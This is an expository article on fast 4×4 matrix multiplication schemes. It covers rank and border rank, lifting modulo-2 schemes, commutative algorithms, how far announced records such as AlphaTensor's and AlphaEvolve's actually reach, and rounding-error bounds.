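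A person vetting a numerical solution should therefore check how the error and the largest coefficient changed during the run. Large coefficients alone don't prove anything, because one can multiply a product's A-coefficients by 1,000 and divide its B-coefficients by 1,000 without changing the result. It is therefore best to balance the coefficients before comparing their sizes.

Using more products makes the method exact again. In the small example, computing q2 at ε = 1 and ε = −1, subtracting the second value from the first, and halving the difference gives exactly a0·b1 + a1·b0. Including a0·b0, the method now uses three products and requires division by 2.

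For very large matrices, the extra products don't affect the exponent, so theorists use border rank freely. *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) describes a building block for 1,024×1,024 matrices that uses 2^21 products, compared with 2^30 in the ordinary method. The 2^21 figure is a border-rank count, so it isn't comparable with the rank of an exact scheme. The proof also needs separate arguments for characteristics 2 and 3, so the number system has to be checked even in theoretical work like this.

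### From modulo 2 to the integers

Many searches run modulo 2, where every coefficient is 0 or 1 and a computer can store a whole row of them in one machine word. To see what can go wrong, drop all six minus signs from Strassen's scheme. The first output entry becomes:

```
c11 = p1 + p4 + p5 + p7
    = a11·b11 + a12·b21
      + 2·(a11·b22 + a12·b22 + a22·b11 + a22·b21 + a22·b22)
```

The entry is correct modulo 2, where the bracket is zero, but wrong over the integers. If every entry of A and B is 1, the formula gives 12 instead of 2.

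Of the 64 Brent equations for 2×2 matrices, 12 now fail over the integers, and in each of them the left-hand side is 2 when it should be 0. The differences between the two sides are worth keeping because they determine where the scheme works. For a scheme with integer coefficients, let g be the greatest common divisor of all the differences. The scheme is correct in exactly those rings where the sum of g ones is 0. If all the differences are 0, it works in every ring. Here g = 2, so the version without signs works in exactly those rings where 1 + 1 = 0.

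*Lifting* tries to repair such a scheme by making it correct modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on. In the first step, each coefficient u becomes u + 2x, where the correction x is 0 or 1. A product of three corrected coefficients is (u + 2x)(v + 2y)(w + 2z). Any term in its expansion with two or more corrections carries a factor of 4 and vanishes modulo 4, which leaves

```
u·v·w + 2·(x·v·w + u·y·w + u·v·z)
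```

The corrections appear only one at a time, so finding them means solving a system of linear equations modulo 2, which computers do quickly.

In the example, the term a11·b22 appears twice in c11, once from p1 and once from p5. Changing the coefficient of p5 in c11 from 1 to 3 raises the total from 2 to 4, which is 0 modulo 4. Making the same change at the other five places where Strassen's scheme has a minus sign repairs all the equations modulo 4. Since 3 and −1 are equal modulo 4, the program can try replacing each 3 with −1. This gives Strassen's original scheme, and checking the Brent equations over the integers confirms that it is correct.

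Usually the program needs more steps. After each one it tries *rational reconstruction*, which looks for small fractions that match the remainders. Modulo 16, for example, 11 can stand for 1/3, because 3·11 = 33 leaves remainder 1. These fractions always have odd denominators, since ½ doesn't exist modulo any power of 2.

The linear equations usually have many solutions, and which one is chosen affects whether the final coefficients are simple. Perminov's program first fixes any correction for which only one of the two options can still match a simple fraction. If the equations have no solution with those corrections fixed, the program drops the restrictions and continues, since reconstruction may still succeed at a later step.

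How much a failure proves depends on when it happens. If the unrestricted equations have no solution at the first step, the scheme has no lift, because any integer scheme that reduced to it modulo 2 would supply a solution. For example, x² = 3 has the solution x = 1 modulo 2 but no solution modulo 4, where squares leave only the remainders 0 and 1.

A failure at a later step may be due to an unlucky earlier choice. For instance, x = 1 solves x² = 9 modulo 8, but neither of its extensions, 1 and 9, solves it modulo 16, even though x = 3 is an exact solution. Every step may also succeed without any simple fractions ever fitting.

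Schemes whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1 need no lifting. Perminov tracks the best coefficients known for 680 matrix formats. After his searches, 276 have schemes that use only −1, 0 and 1, 117 need larger integers and 287 still need fractions. Restrictions on the number system are therefore common among record schemes.

### The 4×4 records

Five schemes matter for 4×4 matrices:

| Scheme | Products | Coefficients | Where it works |
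|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's, used twice (1969) | 49 | −1, 0, 1 | every ring |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | 0 and 1, modulo 2 | rings where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Kaporin (2024) | 48 | complex | complex numbers |
| AlphaEvolve (May 2025) | 48 | complex, with halves | rings that contain ½ and a square root of −1 |
| Dumas and colleagues (June 2025) | 48 | multiples of ⅛ | rings that contain ½ |

AlphaTensor's 47 is the lowest count in the table, but the scheme has a narrow scope. It works in any ring of characteristic 2, including the 256-element number system inside the AES encryption standard. Epoch AI describes it as working only for matrices whose entries are 0 and 1 modulo 2, which is slightly too narrow. A successful lift would have given a 47-product scheme for ordinary numbers, but nobody has published one.

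AlphaEvolve's 48-product scheme was the first to get a lot of attention, but it may not have been the first. Epoch AI credits AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme over the complex numbers, while Dumas and colleagues point out that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in 2024. Both schemes have the same rank and use complex numbers, but they later turned out to differ in scope.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) raised the main practical objection to AlphaEvolve's version on 2 June 2025, which is that many applications multiply real matrices. Davis counted each complex multiplication as three real ones. The algorithm then needs 47 + 3 = 50 real multiplications if only one of its 48 products multiplies two complex numbers, and 3·48 = 144 if all of them do. Both exceed Strassen's 49.

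The objection affects the number of multiplications but not the exponent. Real matrices are also complex matrices, so one can run the whole recursion in complex arithmetic and incur the factor of three only once, at the bottom level. After k levels this takes at most 3·48^k real multiplications, compared with 49^k for Strassen's scheme. But 3·48^k is smaller only when k is at least 54, which means matrices with at least 4^54 rows, or about 3·10^32. If all 48 products are complex, then, the scheme improves on Strassen's asymptotically, but no matrix used in practice will be large enough to benefit.

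Dumas and colleagues answered the objection later that month with an equivalent scheme that has rational coefficients. With real inputs, every factor is real, so the count is 48 real multiplications and Davis's range no longer applies. The scheme also multiplies by constants such as ½ and ⅛, but these multiplications don't count towards the rank and take computers little work. Determining how accurate the rational schemes are requires a separate error analysis.

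Dumas and colleagues relied on the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's scheme, which are changes of coordinates that shuffle its products but leave the scheme as a whole unchanged. They used a group of 32 symmetries to generate all 48 products from two, one producing a family of 16 and the other a family of 32. They then needed to find coordinates in which those two products, and four symmetries that generate the group, were all rational. The remaining products would then be rational too. Finding these coordinates took some informed guessing, and a failure would not have shown that the scheme needed complex numbers.

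### When complex coefficients can be removed

Complex coefficients sometimes come only from the choice of coordinates. Dumas and colleagues show this by introducing them into Strassen's scheme, whose coefficients are all real. They multiply the second row of A by −i, apply the scheme, and multiply the second row of the result by i. The first product becomes (a11 − i·a22)(b11 + b22), so the scheme looks complex, but nothing important about it has changed.

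Moran and colleagues published a systematic test in February 2026. For each product t, arrange its coefficients as three 4×4 matrices: L_t for the entries of A, R_t for the entries of B, and P_t for the outputs, transposed. A change of coordinates uses three invertible matrices X, Y and Z, the same ones for all 48 products, and replaces

```
L_t  with  X · L_t · Y⁻¹
R_t  with  Y · R_t · Z⁻¹
P_t  with  Z · P_t · X⁻¹
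```

Multiplying the three together cancels Y and Z, so the matrix M_t = L_t·R_t·P_t becomes X·M_t·X⁻¹. If the new scheme is rational, all 48 matrices X·M_t·X⁻¹ must be rational too.

A rational number doesn't change when i is replaced by −i. Write a bar for that replacement. If X·M_t·X⁻¹ is rational, it equals its own barred version, and rearranging gives

```
S · M_t = M̄_t · S     for all t,     where S = X̄⁻¹ · X   and   S̄ · S = I
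```

The matrices M_t are known, so the first condition is a set of linear equations for the 16 entries of S. If no invertible S satisfies both conditions, no rational equivalent exists. If such an S exists, we can use it to find X, because each row x of X must satisfy x̄·S = x. Repeating the calculation with the products in the orders R_t·P_t·L_t and P_t·L_t·R_t gives Y and Z.

For AlphaEvolve's scheme, the first round has one solution, apart from multiples of it:

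```
       0  0  0  1
S  =   0  0  i  0
       0  i  0  0
       1  0  0  0
```

Moran and colleagues use this and the other two rounds to construct a rational scheme with 48 products, which confirms the earlier result without guessing.

A negative answer from the test is a proof, but a positive one must be checked by computing the new coefficients and seeing whether they are rational. This is because the test only guarantees that the combined matrices L_t·R_t·P_t become rational, and three complex matrices can have a rational product. Moran and colleagues show that if S is unique up to a multiple and any rational equivalent exists, this procedure finds one. S was unique in all their cases, but they leave open whether the problem could arise in others.

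Kaporin's scheme has no equivalent version with real coefficients, even if they can be irrational, so it can't be equivalent to AlphaEvolve's, which has a real version. Both schemes use 48 multiplications, so the count alone doesn't show that only AlphaEvolve's can be converted to multiply real matrices with 48 real multiplications.

The same test works for square roots other than i. It shows that Smirnov's scheme for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×9 matrix with 104 products, whose coefficients involve √161, has no rational equivalent. This answers the question in the title of Smirnov's paper, at least for changes of coordinates, but an unrelated scheme with 104 products and rational coefficients might still exist.

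A different argument rules out integer coefficients. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the same for M and for X·M·X⁻¹. If a scheme had an integer equivalent, every matrix X·M_t·X⁻¹ would have integer entries, as would any product of them, so all their traces would be integers. In AlphaEvolve's scheme each M_t has trace 1 or 2, but Moran and colleagues found two whose product has trace ½, so the scheme has no integer equivalent.

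The argument also works for fractions with odd denominators, because adding and multiplying them never produces ½. Every rational version of AlphaEvolve's scheme therefore has an even denominator somewhere, so lifting a scheme that works modulo 2 could not have produced it, and no change of coordinates will make it work modulo 2.

These results cover one scheme and its equivalents, but other schemes of the same rank can have simpler coefficients. To multiply a 3×3 matrix by a 3×7 matrix, all known schemes with 49 products used fractions until Perminov found one that uses only −1, 0 and 1.

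### Which rings contain a half

In their abstract, Dumas and colleagues give two different conditions for the scope of their work. They call the rational scheme valid over "any ring except those of characteristic 2", and a few lines later they give an operation count for "any ring containing an inverse of 2". The second condition is correct.

The two wordings agree for fields, which are number systems with commutative multiplication where every non-zero number has an inverse. If 2 isn't 0 in a field, it has an inverse. In other rings, 2 can be non-zero and still have no inverse. For example, the integers modulo 4 have characteristic 4, so the first wording includes them. But doubling a number modulo 4 gives 0 or 2, never 1, so there is no ½ and the scheme's coefficients don't exist.

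Computers use a ring like this all the time. Unsigned 32-bit integers wrap around to 0 after 2^32 − 1, so they form the ring of integers modulo 2^32, which has characteristic 2^32 and contains no ½.

A programmer might avoid the fractions by multiplying the output coefficients by 8, computing 8C, and dividing by 8 at the end. This works for ordinary integers, as long as nothing overflows. In 32-bit arithmetic with wraparound, it loses information, because 8c modulo 2^32 determines an entry c of C only modulo 2^29. Tests on matrices with small entries would not reveal the error, but if the correct entry is 2^30, then 8c = 2^33 wraps around to 0 and the program returns 0.

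Carrying extra bits solves the problem. Each level of recursion multiplies the result by another 8, so it needs three more bits. A 64-bit integer has 32 extra bits, enough for ten levels. Without the extra bits, Strassen's 49-multiplication scheme is the only one in the table that works for 32-bit wraparound integers.

Other members of the 48-product family have their own conditions. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) studies versions whose coefficients involve ½, t and 1/t, where t is a parameter. Its results hold for every non-zero t in every field of characteristic other than 2. This description is accurate because it is limited to fields. Someone who sets t = 3 and uses the scheme in a more general ring needs to check that both 2 and 3 have inverses there.

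### Whether 47 products are enough for ordinary numbers

As far as the public record shows, nobody had found a 47-product scheme outside characteristic 2 by the start of December 2026, leaving aside methods that need commuting entries. Epoch AI still listed the problem as unsolved in late August. In early November, the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in an online catalogue of the best schemes, gave 48 as the best-known rank. AI systems settled several famous problems that autumn, so it makes sense to recheck the catalogue before relying on 48.

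There is also no proof that 47 is impossible. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum and says few people believe it. *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an OpenAI manuscript of 24 November 2026 that gives a general lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up, for multiplying n×n matrices. This bound matters a great deal for large n, but for n = 4 it is only 12, so the possible range for ordinary numbers is still wide.

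OpenAI's matching upper bound, from October, doesn't help with 4×4 matrices either, because it bounds the exponent for very large matrices, which is at most 9/4. The same question about number systems arose for this bound, and *Polynomial Separation of a Shared Tensor Leg and Matrix Multiplication* (2026) answered it by going through the proof. The paper had to replace one proposition with an argument that works over every infinite field. It explains why none of the remaining steps depends on the characteristic, and concludes that the bound of 9/4 holds in every characteristic. A long proof has no short list of coefficients to inspect, so someone has to check each lemma.

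The 48-product scheme is also an awkward starting point for flip-graph search, a popular method used by programs like Perminov's. These programs improve a scheme through flips, which are small moves that rearrange two products sharing a factor without changing the total. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* checked all 3,384 places where two products in the family could share a factor, in exact arithmetic, and found no shared factors. A flip search that starts from one of these schemes has no moves available, so it must first add products and then try to remove more than it added. A flip search stuck at 48 is therefore weak evidence against a 47-product scheme, and the lack of flips doesn't make such a scheme any less likely to exist.

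## Checking recursion and commuting entries before accepting a record

Methods that multiply two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 46 multiplications have existed since 1970. They rely on ab = ba, which is true of numbers but generally false for matrices. Nobody has published a 47-product scheme for ordinary numbers that works without that assumption. Whether 48 is a record therefore depends on which methods it is compared with, and announcements often leave that out.

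### Winograd's inner-product trick

Each entry of a matrix product is the inner product of a row of A and a column of B. In 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, the mathematician Shmuel Winograd found a way to compute many inner products with about half the usual multiplications. As *A Brief History of Matrix Product* (2012) explains, one multiplication gives two of the wanted terms plus some junk, which one can compute in advance and subtract. For 4×4 matrices the method is:

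```
p_i  = a_i1·a_i2 + a_i3·a_i4          (once for each row of A)
q_j  = b_2j·b_1j + b_4j·b_3j          (once for each column of B)

c_ij = (a_i1 + b_2j)(a_i2 + b_1j) + (a_i3 + b_4j)(a_i4 + b_3j) − p_i − q_j
```

Each p_i takes two multiplications, so the four rows take 8, and the four columns take another 8. Each of the 16 outputs needs two more products of its own, which adds 32. The total is 8 + 8 + 32 = 48.

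Expanding one product shows the hidden condition:

```
(a_i1 + b_2j)(a_i2 + b_1j)  =  a_i1·a_i2 + a_i1·b_1j + b_2j·a_i2 + b_2j·b_1j
```

The first and last terms are unwanted, and p_i and q_j remove them. The second term is one of the two we need. The other is a_i2·b_2j, but the expansion gives b_2j·a_i2, with the factors in the wrong order. The order makes no difference when the entries are numbers.

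For blocks it does. Suppose the entries of A and B are themselves 2×2 matrices, all of them zero except these two:

```
a12 = 0 1      b21 = 0 0      a12·b21 = 1 0      b21·a12 = 0 0
      0 0            1 0                0 0                0 1
```

The correct value of c11 is a12·b21, but Winograd's method returns b21·a12, which has its 1 in the opposite corner. Because the method gives wrong answers on blocks, it can't be used recursively.

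Without recursion, Winograd's method never saves more than half the multiplications. Moran and Schwartz (2023), in *Multiplying 2 × 2 Sub-Blocks Using 4 Multiplications*, give its count for n×n matrices as n³/2 + n². At n = 16, Winograd's method uses 2,304 multiplications, slightly fewer than the 2,401 in Strassen's recursion. At n = 32, it uses 17,408 and Strassen's uses 16,807, and Strassen's advantage keeps growing for larger matrices.

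A scheme given as the three tables L, R and P can't have this problem, because L holds only coefficients for A and R only coefficients for B. If the result is given as a formula or a program, a factor that mixes entries of both matrices, such as a_i1 + b_2j, is the warning sign. Running the program on blocks filled with small random integers will usually expose the problem.

### From 48 multiplications to 46

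Waksman (1970), in *On Winograd's Algorithm for Inner Products*, reduced the method to 46 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, but his version divides by 2. It therefore doesn't work in arithmetic modulo 2 or with 32-bit wraparound integers, where ½ doesn't exist.

Rosowski (2019), in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm*, reached the same count without division. His method treats the first column of the result differently from the others:

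```
c_i1 = a_i1(b_11 + a_i2) + a_i2(b_21 − a_i1)
     + a_i3(b_31 + a_i4) + a_i4(b_41 − a_i3)

for j = 2, 3, 4:
c_ij = (a_i1 + b_2j)(a_i2 + b_11 + b_1j) − a_i1(b_11 + a_i2) − b_2j(b_11 + b_1j)
     + (a_i3 + b_4j)(a_i4 + b_31 + b_3j) − a_i3(b_31 + a_i4) − b_4j(b_31 + b_3j)
```

The first column takes 16 multiplications. Half of them, such as a_i1(b_11 + a_i2), reappear as corrections in the other three columns, so they replace Winograd's p_i. The other columns need 24 new products and 6 corrections that involve only B, for a total of 16 + 24 + 6 = 46 multiplications.

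Rosowski's formula works in every ring where multiplication commutes, including the two that Waksman's version excludes. For a single product of two 4×4 matrices of bits, it needs 46 multiplications, compared with AlphaTensor's 47. The gap is wider for 5×5 matrices, where Rosowski's formula needs 85 and the best scheme AlphaEvolve found for blocks needs 93.

*Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) describes a computer search for better methods of this kind at all sizes up to 7×7. The search matched Rosowski's counts at most sizes, including 4×4, and beat none of them. This is some evidence, though not proof, that the 4×4 count of 46 is hard to improve.

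Mixing entries of A and B doesn't always rule out recursion. Rosowski also gives methods that mix them and still work on blocks, because they use transposes (matrices with rows and columns swapped) and the rule AB = (BᵀAᵀ)ᵀ to restore the order of the factors. One of them needs 1,673 multiplications for 14×14 matrices, which gives an exponent of about 2.8125, just above Strassen's 2.807. For 4×4 matrices the same formula gives 58 multiplications, which is not competitive at that size.

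### Who can use these methods

Algorithms that require commuting entries suit the multiplication of small matrices of numbers on hardware where a multiplication takes more time or energy than an addition. Moran and Schwartz put the ratio between 1.5 and 5 for 16-bit integers on Intel's Skylake processors, and say it is typically higher for energy than for time. *Fast Inner-Product Algorithms* (2023) presents a machine-learning chip design that builds on Winograd's trick. With 8 to 16-bit fixed-point inputs, the design achieved higher throughput than the best earlier designs on the same type of platform.

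People multiplying large matrices can use such a method once, at the bottom of another method's recursion, where the entries are numbers rather than blocks. Moran and Schwartz save more by noticing that some recursive schemes use the same sum of blocks in several products, so the corrections for that sum need computing only once. Averaged over a large computation, a 2×2 block product takes about four multiplications. Winograd proved in 1971 that a 2×2 product needs seven, even with commuting entries, but his bound applies to a single product on its own. Strassen's scheme has no repeated sums, so it can't use this saving, and neither can the family of 48-product schemes without shared factors.

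These methods don't help theorists who want a lower exponent, and they don't work for entries that don't commute, such as the quaternions programmers use for rotations in three dimensions. They can also lose accuracy in floating-point arithmetic. If the entries of A are near 10^10 and those of B near 10^−10, then a + b rounds to a and the information in b is lost. Brent (1970) studied these errors in *Error analysis of algorithms for matrix multiplication and triangular decomposition*, and according to Moran and Schwartz, careful scaling makes the method about as stable as the ordinary one.

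For plain numbers, the count of 48 multiplications in AlphaEvolve's scheme is incomplete because it leaves out multiplications by the scheme's own coefficients. In *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a thread on the Julia programming language's forum, one participant doubled every coefficient to remove the halves, then divided the 16 outputs by 8. Counting those divisions gives 48 + 16 = 64, the same as the ordinary method. That total somewhat overstates the work, since dividing by 8 takes very little work on a binary computer. But the participant was right that 48 is a count for blocks, where scaling a block takes almost no work compared with multiplying two.

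### The 56-year-old open problem

In the results section of the AlphaEvolve white paper, released on 14 May 2025, Novikov and colleagues wrote that designing an algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices "with fewer than 49 multiplications over any field with characteristic 0" had been an open problem for 56 years. Taken literally, this is false. Multiplication in a field is commutative, so Winograd's method, which is older than Strassen's, works with 48 multiplications over every field. Waksman's method works with 46 over every field of characteristic 0.

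Readers pointed this out online within days. In the version dated 16 May, Novikov and colleagues changed the phrase to "rank less than 49" and acknowledged in a footnote that algorithms with fewer multiplications exist but can't be applied recursively. This fixes the main error, because rank counts only the products in schemes where each product has one factor formed from A's entries and one from B's. But the same paragraph explains rank as the "number of scalar multiplications", so a reader who skips the footnote could still believe the original false claim.

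"Any field" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody had a scheme for even one such field, or for all of them. AlphaEvolve's scheme needs a square root of −1, which the rational numbers don't have, so it works over some such fields but not all.

The announcement looks more careful, but it doesn't state that the method must work on blocks, which is the condition that excludes Winograd. Novikov and colleagues describe multiplying 4×4 complex-valued matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, and call Strassen's algorithm the previous best "in this setting". The only setting they mention is complex-valued matrices, and complex numbers commute. They used the same phrase in the white paper's abstract, which also omits the condition, and kept it in the preprint they posted on 16 June 2025, which they had not replaced by May 2026. A specialist will assume the condition, but other readers have no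 way to know about it.

Later accounts dropped even this qualifier. R&D World reported that Strassen's 49 steps "had never been beaten for general matrices". DeepLearning.AI, in *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, called the result the first such progress in 56 years, though it mentioned the earlier result for binary values. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) correctly uses the word "rank" but credits AlphaEvolve with the first rank-48 algorithm over the complex numbers "and also the real field". The claim about the real field probably comes from a table caption in the white paper, which correctly notes that the complex scheme can multiply real matrices. However, doing so required complex arithmetic until Dumas and colleagues published their rational version.

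### AlphaTensor's 47

Much the same had happened in October 2022, when Fawzi and colleagues announced AlphaTensor's scheme with 47 products. One online commenter put 47 into the recursion formula, got an exponent of log₄ 47 ≈ 2.777, and concluded that AlphaTensor had beaten Strassen's method for ordinary matrices. The calculation was right, but the scheme works only where 1 + 1 = 0, and the commenter soon added a correction. Another reader admitted missing the restriction while skimming.

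Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) stated the scope clearly. Their title, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵*, names the number system, and they described the 47-product scheme as "applicable to coefficient domains of characteristic 2". That same month they found a second 47-product scheme that isn't equivalent to AlphaTensor's, and reduced its 5×5 record from 96 products to 95 under the same restriction.

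The AlphaEvolve white paper instead understates the scope of an earlier result. Like Epoch AI, it limits AlphaTensor's result to the field with two elements. This does less harm than overstating the scope would.

### Kaporin's earlier scheme

The correction of 16 May did not change the next sentence, which claims that AlphaEvolve was the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm for complex 4×4 matrices. Kaporin (2024) had already announced one in the abstract of *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, which the journal received in March 2024 and accepted that July. The abstract also announces a scheme with 32 products for multiplying a 2×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix. Novikov and colleagues list 33 as the best known count for that size and 32 as AlphaEvolve's improvement, so Kaporin had announced at least two of their 14 improved counts before they did.

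Both 4×4 schemes work on blocks, so they give the same exponent, but they were found in quite different ways. Kaporin used symmetries of matrix multiplication to reduce the number of unknowns and equations, then solved the remaining equations with a numerical least-squares program. AlphaEvolve used language models to rewrite a search program.

AlphaEvolve's scheme was also announced with stronger evidence than Kaporin's 48-product scheme. AlphaEvolve's coefficients are exact, whereas the reference list of *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* cites a separate file in which Kaporin verified the scheme "exact up to the floating point tolerance". That check can't rule out a border-rank approximation. Moran and colleagues have since treated Kaporin's scheme as a valid complex algorithm that isn't equivalent to AlphaEvolve's.

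Kaporin should therefore get credit for announcing 48 multiplications first. AlphaEvolve's scheme was new, and it was more useful for real matrices after Dumas and colleagues converted it.

### Judging a record

The first step is to name the class of methods within which the result is being compared. For matrix multiplication, this means stating the number systems where the method works, whether it works on blocks, whether it is exact, and whether its count is for one product or an average over many. Dropping a requirement widens the class without removing any methods, so the best count can only stay the same or fall.

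The next step is to list the best earlier result in that class and in each wider one. For exact methods that multiply one pair of 4×4 matrices, the list just before AlphaEvolve's announcement looked like this:

| Where the method works | Works on blocks? | Lowest count |
|---|---|---|
| Every ring | yes | 49 (Strassen, 1969) |
| Rings where 1 + 1 = 0 | yes | 47 (AlphaTensor, 2022) |
| Complex numbers | yes | 48 (Kaporin, 2024) |
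| Commutative rings with ½ | no | 46 (Waksman, 1970) |
| All commutative rings | no | 46 (Rosowski, 2019) |

AlphaEvolve's scheme works on blocks in any ring that contains ½ and a square root of −1. Strassen's 49 multiplications was the lowest count previously shown to work for all such rings, so AlphaEvolve's 48 was a record there. It tied with Kaporin's method among those that only have to work for complex numbers, and a result from 1970 used two fewer multiplications among methods that don't have to work on blocks. An accurate announcement could have given all three comparisons in two sentences.

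The entries for such a list are hard to find. The papers by Winograd, Waksman, Rosowski and Kaporin don't have "matrix multiplication" in their titles. Winograd's is called "A new algorithm for inner product", and Kaporin's first appeared in Russian. The University of Lille's catalogue is the obvious place to look for schemes that work on blocks, but its comments on the 48-product scheme begin with AlphaEvolve, and it doesn't cover methods that need commuting entries. A search should therefore include the names of the equations and subproblems involved, other languages, and papers that cite the old baseline. The same difficulty arises outside matrix multiplication, where AI systems have been credited with solving Erdős problems whose solutions were already in the literature.

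Asking a specialist in each wider class also helps, because they may recognise an old result under its old name. Novikov and colleagues had the correct baseline for rank, apart from Kaporin's paper, but they still published a claim that people familiar with Winograd's method could refute within days.

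## Deriving the bound on rounding error

Two schemes that satisfy the Brent equations and use the same number of products can lose very different amounts of accuracy to rounding. The possible loss depends on the coefficients in L, R and P, so someone checking a scheme can bound the loss before anyone implements it.

The bound has this form:

```
largest error in any entry of C  ≤  f · ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ · ε
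```

Here ε is the *machine precision*, the largest relative error that one arithmetic operation can introduce, which is about 1.1·10^−16 in double precision. The *max norm* ‖A‖ is the largest absolute value among the entries of A. The factor f depends on the scheme, the size of the matrices and the number of levels of recursion, but not on the entries. The bound leaves out terms in ε², which are negligible unless f is enormous.

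### The ordinary method

Assume that whenever a computer adds or multiplies two numbers, it returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most ε. In the ordinary method, an entry of C is a sum of n products. Each product goes through at most n roundings, one when the computer forms it and up to n − 1 as it adds up the sum. This gives

```
error in c_ij  ≤  n · ( |a_i1|·|b_1j| + … + |a_in|·|b_nj| ) · ε
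```

This bound is *entry-wise* because it involves only row i of A and column j of B. Replacing every |a| with ‖A‖ and every |b| with ‖B‖ gives the weaker, *norm-wise* bound n²·‖A‖·‖B‖·ε, so f = n² for the ordinary method.

### One level of Strassen's scheme

Now we split A and B into four m × m blocks each, where m = n/2. We assume the method for multiplying blocks satisfies the norm-wise bound with f = f_old. We can derive f for the whole product by tracking one of the seven products, p1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22), from start to finish.

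The derivation begins with two sums, S = a11 + a22 and T = b11 + b22. The entries of S are at most 2‖A‖ in size. Adding k terms rounds each term at most k times, counting one rounding for multiplying it by its coefficient. S therefore has an error of at most 2·2‖A‖·ε, and T has an error of at most 2·2‖B‖·ε. Counting the extra rounding makes these bounds slightly loose for Strassen's scheme, whose coefficients need no multiplication, but it lets the same rule work for every scheme.

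The computer next multiplies the rounded S by the rounded T. The block method adds an error of at most f_old·2‖A‖·2‖B‖·ε. The error already in S is also multiplied by T. Each entry of that product is a sum of m terms, so it can be as large as m·(2·2‖A‖·ε)·2‖B‖. The error in T can add the same amount.

Finally, the computer adds p1 to three other products to form c11, which puts it through at most four more roundings. The entries of p1 are at most m·2‖A‖·2‖B‖ in size, so these roundings add up to 4m·4‖A‖·‖B‖·ε. In units of ‖A‖·‖B‖·ε, the errors that reach c11 through p1 are:

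```
from multiplying the blocks     4 · f_old
from rounding in S              4 · 2m
from rounding in T              4 · 2m
from adding up c11              4 · 4m

total                           4 · (f_old + 8m)
```

The 4 in front is the *weight* of p1, the largest value of S times the largest value of T when all entries of A and B are at most 1. The other products in c11 work the same way, with no more than eight roundings each:

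```
p1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)      2 · 2 = 4
p4 = a22 (b21 − b11)             1 · 2 = 2
p5 = (a11 + a12) b22             2 · 1 = 2
p7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)      2 · 2 = 4

12
```

The minus signs don't reduce the weights, because the entries of A and B can have any sign. Most of these terms cancel in exact arithmetic, but their rounding errors generally don't.

The weights for c22 also add up to 12, while c12 and c21 each have two products of weight 2, which gives 4. A bound on the largest error has to cover the worst entry, so

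```
f_new  =  12 · (f_old + 8m)
```

The number 12 is the *growth factor* of Strassen's scheme. For any scheme, it is the largest value, over all outputs c, of

```
sum over products t of   |P[c, t]| · (sum of |L[t, ·]|) · (sum of |R[t, ·]|)
```

Rescaling a row of L and undoing it in R changes individual coefficients but not the growth factor, so the growth factor needs no balancing first. It also reveals approximate schemes of the border-rank kind. For example, the earlier two-product approximation to a0·b1 + a1·b0 divides by a small number. If that number is 10^−8, the growth factor is about 2·10^8, and multiplying this by the machine precision gives an error of about 2·10^−8. This agrees with the earlier estimate of at most eight correct digits.

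### Repeating the step

Suppose the recursion stops after ℓ levels, at blocks of size n0, and the ordinary method multiplies those. The calculation starts from f = n0² and applies the step ℓ times. Solving the recurrence gives

```
f  =  12^ℓ · (n0² + 9.6·n0)  −  9.6·n
```

For n = 1,024 and four levels of recursion, the smallest blocks have size 64 and f is about 98 million. In double precision, the error is then at most 1.1·10^−8 times ‖A‖·‖B‖. For the ordinary method, f is about a million, so Strassen's bound is 93 times larger.

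Each level of recursion contributes a factor of 12 to the bound, but it also halves the size of the blocks that the ordinary method has to multiply, which divides their bound by 4. The net loss is a factor of 3 per level, or 81 over four levels, and rounding in the extra additions accounts for the rest. Continuing the recursion down to single numbers would take ten levels and raise the error bound to about 7·10^−5, so the number of levels is a scope condition of any accuracy claim.

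This derivation follows Dumas and colleagues, who prove the bound for every recursive scheme of this type. *Improving the Numerical Stability of Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ballard, Benson and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar, earlier bound with the same growth factor. In that earlier bound, the term for rounding in the additions grows with the number of levels, and f in the example is 127 million instead of 98 million. The bound from Dumas and colleagues is tighter because it uses the fact that every intermediate result is a product of two blocks, which limits its size. Either bound is adequate for comparing schemes, since the growth factor to the power ℓ dominates both.

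### Growth factors of the 4×4 schemes

Strassen's scheme has a growth factor of 12² = 144 over two levels, because the weights of the two levels multiply. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives the growth factors of the rational schemes with 48 products and of several 2×2 schemes. The table lists the squares of the 2×2 figures so that they can be compared with the 4×4 figures.

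| Scheme for 4×4 matrices | Products | Growth factor, max norm | Growth factor, 2-norm on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's, two levels | 49 | 144 | 46.6 |
| Winograd's variant of Strassen's, two levels | 49 | 324 | 64 |
| Dumas and colleagues' 2×2 variant (2024), two levels | 49 | 306 | 35.6 |
| First rational scheme (2025) | 48 | 288 | 38.2 |
| More accurate rational scheme (2026) | 48 | 148 | 25.5 |

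Compared with Strassen's algorithm, the first rational scheme saves one multiplication in 49 but doubles the growth factor in the max norm. The doubling happens at every level of recursion, so after five levels, which require matrices with at least 1,024 rows, the main term of the bound is 2^5 = 32 times larger than Strassen's. That weakens the guarantee by five bits, or about one and a half decimal digits.

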